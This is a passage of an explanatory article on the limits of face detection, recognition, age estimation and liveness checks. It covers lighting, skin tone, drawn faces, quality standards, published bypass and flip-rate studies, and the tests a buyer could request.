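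Engineers can also brighten a picture before running the detector. *TSCnet* (2025) reports that DSFD reached an AP of 39.4% on DARK FACE with the best of several brightening programs. That is much higher than the 16.1% above, but the two tests may have used different pictures or versions of DSFD. However, *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that some programs whiten parts of the picture or damage its structure, which may make faces harder to locate. In that study, which used YOLOv8 as the detector, the AP fell substantially with every program when a box had to overlap the true one by 0.7 to count. An imprecise box could also cause problems for alignment.

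In a backlit photograph from the same study, the detector found more of the people's faces after the image was brightened. Backlight makes detection difficult because a camera exposing for a bright window records the face in only a few dark shades. One photograph can't show how often this causes a miss, and DARK FACE doesn't separate backlight or strong side light from general darkness.

### Artificial changes in brightness and contrast

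Tests that alter ordinary photographs are less realistic, but they can change one thing at a time. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) altered a standard set of face photographs in 20 ways, each at five strengths, then tested 19 recognition models and three commercial services. The table gives averages over the five strengths. The last three columns show how many pictures each service rejected, often with the message that it had detected no face.

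| Change | ArcFace accuracy | Aliyun rejected | iFLYTEK rejected | Tencent rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness | 99.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Contrast | 92.9% | 35.0% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 93.2% | 90.0% | 71.8% | 48.9% |

Changing the brightness did little harm, but changing the contrast did much more. When Aliyun's service accepted a picture with altered contrast, it was right 99.8% of the time, so nearly all of its failures came from rejecting pictures rather than confusing one person with another. The 19 recognition models did not have this problem because Kang and colleagues had aligned the faces before altering them.

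The tests follow an earlier benchmark for object recognition in which the contrast change moves every pixel closer to the average. If these tests did the same, a cascade's normalisation should have cancelled most of the change. Many neural networks don't normalise each face in an equivalent way, but they can learn from examples to tolerate low contrast. One of the 19 models, AdaFace, still scored 99.1%.

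The damage from noise suggests that at night, grain in the picture may matter more than the darkness itself. *COD10K-C* (2026) reports a similar pattern, although it tested software that finds camouflaged objects. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on that software, but noise lowered one model's score by 22.8% and motion blur by 25.1%. The paper attributes this to brightness and contrast changes leaving the picture's spatial structure intact.

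In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) simulated police searches with computer-generated faces. They used RetinaFace and ArcFace to compare each altered face with 167 faces on file. Changes in brightness and contrast caused fewer missed matches than blur or low resolution did. False matches were rare overall, but low contrast or high brightness could produce relatively many.

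The contrast setting multiplied every pixel by a constant between 0.25 and 4, so constants below 1 dimmed the whole image evenly. The brightness setting added as much as 100 to every pixel, and at that maximum any pixel above 155 turned pure white. None of the settings imitates a shadow that falls on only part of a face. The software computed an embedding even when RetinaFace found no face, so some of the missed matches may be detection failures.

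### Exposure and skin tone

Exposure affects people differently because the same light produces different brightness on different skin. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) studied police photographs of 2,798 white and 5,929 African American women. An ArcFace-type model gave somewhat lower similarity scores to photographs of the same white woman than to photographs of the same African American woman.

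The researchers measured the median brightness of the facial skin in each photograph of white and African American women, then selected pairs of photographs from each group with equally small differences in brightness. Among the 1,000 best-matched pairs from each group, the gap between the groups' similarity scores was 46.8% smaller than before. Average scores rose by 4.2% for white women and 1.4% for African American women. Brightness may not account for the whole change, because photographs with the same exposure may also have come from the same camera or been taken closer together in time.

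Overexposure was a particular problem in the photographs of white women. In at least 2,197 of them, a quarter or more of the skin pixels were nearly white, which erases detail. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) found that overexposure harms recognition more for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, while underexposure harms both groups about equally. Both findings can be true, since overexposure could be more common in photographs of pale skin and still do more damage in those of dark skin.

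That study also measured exposure from the sclera, the white of the eye. The sclera varies much less from person to person than skin does, so measuring it helps distinguish dim light from dark skin. These measurements predicted recognition errors almost as well as measurements from the skin did.

Pangelinan and colleagues had found earlier that photographs of different people are more likely to produce a false match when both are underexposed or both are overexposed. If the exposures differ greatly, the software makes fewer false matches but misses more true matches. Masks had a similar effect, perhaps because sharing an exposure or a mask makes embeddings more alike. In the tests by Cuellar and colleagues, Black women had the most false matches under many conditions. As the pictures got worse, the groups differed more in missed matches and less in false matches.

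### Shadow in drawings and paintings

Soft shading usually helps a detector, as it did with the shaded illustration, but the effect of ink shadows is less predictable. The table gives values of the formula for line drawings, $(e-c)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, for the earlier drawing with three kinds of shadow added. The calculation assumes that each band fills a fifth of the window.

| Drawing | Ink in eye band ($e$) | Ink in cheek band ($c$) | Ink in window ($q$) | Normalised difference |
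|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines only | 15% | 0% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Black shadow in the eye sockets | 50% | 0% | 17% | 1.33 |
| Hatching on the cheeks | 15% | 30% | 16% | −0.41 |
| Left half of the window solid black | 57.5% | 50% | 55% | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the drawing passes easily if the eye sockets are shadowed, but fails if the cheeks are hatched or half the face is black. Solid black hides the outlines of an eye and half the mouth, and replaces them with one long edge down the middle of the face. Hatching adds dozens of edges that don't follow the direction of any facial feature. Both effects are uncommon in photographs and could confuse HOG and neural detectors. A fair test would run detectors on the same drawn characters with several kinds of shading, but no such test appears to exist.

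The closest available evidence comes from a study of Tenebrism, a style of painting with extreme contrasts of light and dark, best known from Caravaggio. *New Challenges of Face Detection in Paintings based on Deep Learning* (Bengamra, Mzoughi and colleagues, 2021) uses 409 images of Tenebrist paintings, containing 1,159 faces. Faster R-CNN, a neural detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, was trained on photographs of faces and reached an average precision of 29.05% on the paintings. Retraining only the last classification stage on paintings raised this to 48.35%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 79.6%. The gain from retraining the earlier layers suggests that the features learned from photographs were a poor fit for the paintings.

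The size of the gain is uncertain. Bengamra and colleagues say they counted a box only if its overlap with the true one was at least 0.75, but the last figure is close to one they give elsewhere for an overlap of 0.5. Across five different splits of their pictures into training and test sets, the AP ranged from 64.7% to 83.1%. The collection includes several pictures of the same painting. If pictures of the same painting ended up in both the training and the test set, the test was too easy.

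The study doesn't show that the strong shadows caused the poor initial result. Many of the painted faces are in profile, partly covered or low in resolution, and the team didn't compare them with faces in evenly lit paintings. The team also varied the contrast of the training pictures, which should have helped if contrast were the main obstacle. This raised one network's AP from 79.8% to 80.1% but lowered another's from 83.9% to 81.1%.

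### Measuring the light before matching

A passport office can check the lighting in a photograph and retake it if necessary before storing it. The international standard for such checks, ISO/IEC 29794-5, was first published in April 2025. The University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* explains that quality means how useful a picture is for recognition, so an attractive portrait can score badly. ISO's *Information technology* (2025) lists illumination uniformity and dynamic range among its measures, along with sharpness, head pose and occlusion.

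Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes free software called OFIQ that implements the standard, described in BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* (2024). To measure illumination uniformity, OFIQ takes an area on each side of the face and records what share of its pixels falls at each brightness level. It then adds up the smaller of the two shares at every level:

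$$U = \sum_i \min(h_L(i),\, h_R(i))$$

$U$ is 1 if both sides have the same mix of brightness and 0 if they have no brightness level in common. Suppose 10% of the left side is dark, 60% medium and 30% bright, while the right side is 70% dark and 30% medium. Then $U$ is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0, or 0.4.

This detects strong side light but misses a shadow that falls equally on both cheeks, which can disrupt a cascade detector more. It also can't distinguish pigment from shadow, so it would count paint or a tattoo on one side of the face as uneven lighting.

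Dynamic range depends on the entropy of the brightness levels, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels at level $i$. A picture that uses 64 levels equally often has an entropy of 6 bits. Halving the light reduces this to about 32 levels and 5 bits, so even dimming lowers the score although it doesn't affect a cascade's result.

NIST tests such software in an evaluation called Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD). NIST reports that all the submitted algorithms had some success, but the most common measures were the number of faces, head pose, open eyes and the distance between the eyes. Lighting is not on that list, so fewer developers may have submitted algorithms that measure it. OFIQ's developers chose its algorithms partly by their accuracy in this evaluation, according to Busch's slides, *Face Image Quality* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics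 image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*, OFIQ's users saw a preview of version 2.0 in January 2026, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border databases, plans to adopt it.

The ISO (2025) standard covers software that inspects a single picture. Such software can flag an overexposed photograph, but it can't detect a difference in exposure between two photographs that are each acceptable, which Pangelinan's team linked to lower similarity scores. It also has to locate a face before it can measure the light on it, so a face too dark to detect gets no lighting score.

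## What this means for recognition software in use

Companies that sell face software warn their customers about covered faces and poor light, but most don't mention drawings. This omission matters most in age and identity checks, where the software can do harm by accepting the wrong face or rejecting the right one.

### What suppliers tell their customers

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is the most explicit about drawings. Its face matching service, Rekognition, "does not support the recognition of faces from cartoons, animated characters, or nonhuman entities". AWS also doesn't support images in which hair, hands or objects hide a large part of the face. These are limits on intended use and don't imply that the software returns an error when given a cartoon. For detection, AWS warns only that the software may miss obscured faces or give them lower confidence scores.

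Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, which covers the company's Face service, lists masks, scarves, eye patches, large bandages, very dark glasses, baseball caps and large facial tattoos as possible obstacles. Microsoft also asks customers to check for faces that are too dark, too bright, backlit or lit mainly from one side. The document doesn't mention drawings, but in it Microsoft advises against backgrounds with pictures of people in them, presumably because its detector can find those faces too.

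Google's free MediaPipe software includes small face detectors for phones. Bazarevsky and Kartynnik (2021), who documented one of them, expect it to perform worse in poor light or when faces overlap, and they rule out using it to identify people. Google's *Face Detection* warns that a different detector may miss poorly lit or partly hidden faces. Neither document mentions drawings.

The MediaPipe figures show how much a detector's precision depends on the test pictures. On pictures that each contain exactly one face, the average precision figures were 99.6% and 99.8%. The average was 89.3% when Bazarevsky and Kartynnik tested 60 pictures with faces from each of 17 world regions, adding the same 40 pictures without faces each time. If most of the 60 pictures contain a single face, the lower figure means about seven false positives per region, presumably nearly all in the 40 pictures without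 faces. The documentation describes those 40 only as smartphone photographs, so a buyer can't tell whether any show posters or cartoons.

### How an age check can accept a game character

Age checks have become common in Britain since July 2025, when new child-protection duties under the Online Safety Act took effect. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) describes their scale as unprecedented. Some checks use facial age estimation software, which estimates a person's age from an image. The platform then compares the estimate with its minimum age.

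Suppliers disagree about whether customers should estimate age from faces. AWS suggests combining its liveness check with age estimation on platforms with age limits. Microsoft advises customers not to infer age from faces, has retired the feature from general use, and warns that it hasn't tested its face service heavily on people under 18.

An age check starts with a face detector, and earlier sections showed that detectors often accept drawn and rendered faces. The age model then processes whatever the detector has found. Many such models divide their answer among several ages $a_k$, giving each a share $p_k$, and the software takes the average:

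$$\hat y = \sum_k a_k\, p_k, \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1$$

If an age-estimation model gives 20% to age 10, 50% to age 14 and 30% to age 20, its estimate is the weighted average, 15. The percentages also add up to 100% for a game character, so the character gets an age too. Like a recognition model given a picture of a cushion, the age model has no output that means "this is not a person". Unless the platform adds a separate check for that, a character with adult proportions may pass the age check.

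### What children and parents reported

Internet Matters, a British non-profit organisation, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 in September and October 2025 and held focus groups with 23 children and 21 parents in February 2026. In its report *The Online Safety Act* (2026), 46% of the surveyed children called age checks easy to bypass, and 32% said they had bypassed one in the previous two months. Most of the common methods did not involve faces, such as entering a false birth date (13%), using someone else's login (9%) or using someone else's device (8%). Only 3%, or about 38 children, said they had used a random photo to pass a facial age check.

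The better-known stories come from the focus groups. The mother of a 12-year-old boy said she had caught him drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check then put his age at 15. An 11-year-old girl gave a second-hand account, having seen clips online of people using video game characters to pass age checks. Euronews (2026) reported both methods, but its article is not independent evidence because it covers the same research.

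The moustache may not have caused the wrong estimate. Another 12-year-old boy told Internet Matters that Roblox, a gaming platform, had also estimated his age as 15, and he mentioned no disguise. Testing the moustache's effect would require running the same check on the same face with and without it.

### What researchers measured

In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) made that comparison by digitally adding stubble, lipstick, eye makeup or a moustache to under-age faces from three public collections. They tested seven age-estimation models on the faces, using a minimum age of 13. The overlays were simple and visibly artificial, but the researchers also made more realistic versions with an image generator.

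Their main measure is the flip rate. To calculate it, they took the under-age faces that a model classified correctly before the change and found the share that it classified as 13 or older afterwards. The table gives averages over all the models and collections.

| Change | Flip rate, simple overlay | Flip rate, generated version | Average change in estimated age, simple overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
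| Stubble (a beard in the generated version) | 20.8% | 36.3% | +2.9 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% | +1.6 years |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 9.8% | −0.2 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% | +0.1 years |

The simple moustache had the least effect, despite its prominence in the news. It raised the models' age estimates for some children and lowered them for others, and the overall share of correct answers stayed at about 88%. The generated moustaches had a larger effect, so the effect of a real one probably depends on how convincing it is.

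The models classified about 12% of the unaltered under-age faces as 13 or older. On a separate set of unaltered pictures, their average errors ranged from 3.2 to 9.0 years. An estimate of 15 for a 12-year-old boy is off by 3 years, which is less than the average error of even the best model in the study.

Stubble flipped 42.5% to 61.4% of MiVOLO's correct answers, depending on the collection, but at most 7.3% of those from LLaVA-1.6, a general vision-language model. MiVOLO normally uses the body as well as the face, but the researchers could give it only faces. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes, although the difference was small for stubble (19.2% against 17.9%) and the moustache. The flip rate for stubble ranged by ethnic group from 13.9% for East Asian faces to 24.0% for Indian faces.

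These averages may understate the risk for the children most likely to try a disguise. Many of the faces belong to children far younger than 13, including one collection of children aged 3 to 9. An 11- or 12-year-old needs a much smaller increase in estimated age to pass. The paper gives no separate rates for those ages.

Sarridis and colleagues also tried a light form of retraining, in which they left each model's features unchanged and trained a small two-layer network on top of them to separate under-age faces from older ones. They added only one altered picture for every 100 under-age pictures. The best of the five training methods they tried sorts the training pictures into clusters and adjusts how much each cluster counts. With ordinary training, stubble still flipped about 34% of the answers based on MiVOLO's features. The cluster method reduced this to 3.7%, and its rates across all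 seven models ranged from 0.7% to 5.8%.

The large recovery was measured on the same four kinds of overlay used in training, so a real eyebrow pencil might fool the retrained networks more often. The test set also contained only under-age faces, so a network that refused everybody would have had a flip rate of zero. The paper doesn't report how many people aged 13 or older the retrained networks wrongly refused.

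Sarridis and colleagues caution that they simulated the changes and tested face-based age estimation on its own. A platform may also use account activity and other signals, which could correct a wrong estimate. Their figures therefore don't show how many disguised children would get past a complete system.

### What a liveness check adds

Microsoft describes a liveness check as testing whether a detected human face is real and present. Its version uses the device's screen to change the light on the user's face, because a three-dimensional head reflects the changing light differently from a flat printed photograph. Very bright surroundings can overwhelm the screen's light and make a real person fail. AWS analyses a short selfie video for signs of printed photographs, screens and 3D masks, and for recorded or synthetic video that bypasses the camera.

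The next table separates the questions. The "Live person" column gives the correct answer, which a real check won't always reach.

| In front of the camera | Face detected | Live person | Age estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game character on a screen | Often | No | A number without meaning |
| Photograph of an adult on a phone | Yes | No | Perhaps right, but for someone else |
| Twelve-year-old with drawn stubble | Yes | Yes | Possibly too high |

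The Age Verification Providers Association, the suppliers' trade body, answered the Internet Matters findings in its *Response to Internet Matters report*. It pointed out that entering a false birth date gets a user past a form, not past age-estimation software. Internet Matters also confirmed to the association that drawn-on facial hair came up only in focus groups. Where such tricks work, the association blames poor implementation, since credible liveness detection "should not be defeated by a drawn moustache or a cartoon character".

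The association is right about the cartoon. But a boy with a drawn moustache is a live person, so a liveness check that works perfectly should accept him. The age model then has to estimate his age correctly despite the moustache. A supplier could train another check to detect drawn-on hair, but that check would need its own tests and might also reject people with tattoos or heavy makeup.

The association also recommends limiting the number of attempts, as Microsoft does for liveness checks. If a child had a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Attempts with the same face aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. A strict limit also shuts out genuine users who need several tries.

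### How laboratories test liveness

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing and reporting how well a system detects fake presentations. A laboratory presents printed photographs, masks or other fakes to the product and counts how many it accepts. It also tests real users and counts how many the product rejects. The two error rates are

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks accepted}}{\text{attacks made}}, \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{real users' attempts rejected}}{\text{real users' attempts}}$$

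The initials stand for attack presentation and bona fide presentation classification error rate.

iBeta, an American laboratory, has tested both Microsoft's and Amazon's products. According to iBeta's *Microsoft PAD Retest Confirmation Letter* (2025), the testers used 11 kinds of attack and made five fakes of each kind for every test subject. That came to 330 attacks, which implies six subjects, and none of the attacks succeeded. iBeta's *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) reports no successes in 750 attacks.

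Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance that none of $n$ independent attacks succeeds is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% for 330 attacks when $p$ is 0.9%, and for 750 attacks when $p$ is 0.4%. Attacks of the same kind on the same few subjects aren't fully independent, so the uncertainty is greater than calculated here. The results also don't cover kinds of attack that the laboratory didn't try.

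Neither letter gives the error rate for real users, which is left to a final report. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, a list of products that includes several from the summer of 2026, gives a limit of 15% for that rate. A product that rejected one real user in seven could meet the limit, and a customer who read only the letter would see the 0% figure for attacks but not the rate for real users.

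### When an identity check rejects a real face

In October 2025, Wired reported on people with birthmarks, craniofacial conditions and other facial differences who couldn't pass face checks, including some run by public agencies. These are individual accounts, like those from the British focus groups, so they don't give a failure rate. But the harm can be greater, since a person may lose access to a benefit or an official document.

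The failure can occur at any step. The detector may find no face, or the alignment step may put the eyes and mouth in the wrong places. An image-quality check may reject the picture, and the liveness check may treat an unusual shape or surface as a mask. Comparing the two photographs may be easier than when someone is wearing a surgical mask, because the one on file shows the same birthmark or scar as the new one. But this doesn't help if an earlier step has failed, and a second attempt may fail for the same reason.

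Microsoft calls a fallback method, such as an access code sent to a customer's phone, "critical" and adds that some people may have to use it every time. It also recommends letting people register a new photograph immediately after a failure, which would help someone whose face has changed after surgery but not someone whose face the detector can't find. Microsoft advises against using the service where neither a human reviewer nor a second method is available.

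### One threshold, two harms

An operator could try to help people whom the software wrongly rejects by lowering the match threshold. In Microsoft's table of expected false match rates, each step of 0.1 in the threshold changes the rate by a factor of ten, so for a threshold $t$

$$F = 10^{-10t}$$

At the default threshold of 0.5, one in 100,000 comparisons between strangers produces a match. Microsoft describes this rate as theoretical and warns that real rates may vary.

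Suppose a bank checks a million genuine customers, of whom 1,000 have facial differences, and 100,000 impostors who use their own faces. The false match rates in the next table come from Microsoft's table, but the rejection rates are invented. The next table assumes that everyone has passed the detection and liveness steps.

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Customers with facial differences rejected | Other customers rejected |
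|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 on average | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.5% |

If the bank lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, it accepts 110 more customers with facial differences but also 99 more impostors. If it raises the threshold to 0.6, it stops nearly all the impostors but turns away another 150 of those customers. No threshold removes both harms, but the bank can keep a strict one without refusing service if it offers another way to verify identity. Impostors will choose that alternative if it is easier to defeat than the face check.

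The bank might not notice the problem in its overall figures. At a threshold of 0.5, customers with facial differences fail 30 times as often as other customers, but they raise the rejection rate for all customers only from 0.50% to 0.51%.

The right setting also depends on the purpose. AWS gives example similarity thresholds of 95 out of 100 for identity checks and 80 for organising photographs and videos, where a false match usually does little damage. For liveness checks, AWS tells customers in its *Face Liveness Shared Responsibility Model* to try several thresholds and weigh false accepts against false rejects themselves.

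Age thresholds involve the same choice. Suppose a platform with a minimum age of 13 accepts only people whose estimated age is at least 16. If the software correctly estimates a 12-year-old boy's age as 12, the average effect of simulated stubble would raise that estimate to 14.9, and the stricter threshold would still keep him out. It would also keep out an undisguised 14-year-old whose age the software estimated correctly.

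### Which pictures official evaluations use

NIST's continuing evaluation of recognition software mainly uses photographs taken for visa and other immigration applications, at border crossings and after arrests. Its tests of age estimation use similar pictures. An official or a photographer took nearly all the pictures in both sets with the subject present, so they are a good basis for predicting errors at a border or in a police database of arrest photographs.

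These collections contain cartoons or game characters only by accident, so the false match rates don't apply to drawings, including police sketches. The recognition tests also don't measure liveness detection, so a high rank in them is no evidence that a product would reject a photograph shown on a phone.

Covered faces and shadows are less common in official photographs than in everyday ones. Visa photographs have to show the whole face in even light, and the police can usually control the light and pose when they photograph someone under arrest. Border webcams produce more varied pictures. NIST's 2020 mask results don't extend to sunglasses, hair, bandages or a shadow across the cheeks.

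A supplier's own figures can have the same limitation. AWS cites an iBeta evaluation in which Rekognition, at a threshold of 95, matched at least 99.97% of same-person pairs in each of six demographic groups, wrongly rejecting no more than about three in 10,000. The pictures had good lighting, no blur and no covered faces. AWS warns that a doorway camera with poorer light and lower resolution will probably have different error rates from a phone.

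### Tests a buyer could ask for

Microsoft strongly recommends a trial at the place where the system will run, with the people who will use it. The supplier should run the complete product at the thresholds it intends to use. A buyer could ask for these tests:

1. Show the camera drawings, game characters, printed photographs and faces on screens. Record how many the detector finds and how many the liveness check then rejects.
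2. Photograph the same people with and without real masks, glasses, hats and hair over the face. Count a failure to process the picture as a rejection, and report it separately from a failed match.
3. Photograph people with a range of skin tones in front light, side light, backlight and dim light. Include a shadow that falls equally on both cheeks.
4. For an age check, test volunteers just below and just above the minimum age, with and without real makeup and drawn facial hair. Report how many older people the software refuses as well as how many younger ones it accepts.
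5. Invite people with various facial differences. Record the step at which each failure occurs, how many attempts each person needs, and whether the fallback works.

The number of people tested matters as much as the choice of conditions. If the system accepts all 50 participants with facial differences, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, by the same calculation as for the liveness attacks. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the buyer would need about 300 participants and no failures. Few buyers could find that many, but suppliers and government agencies could pool their results.

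The buyer should also ask for iBeta's full report, which includes the error rate for real users, and should repeat the trial after an update. AWS warns that results may change if its service changes or if a customer submits a different kind of image.
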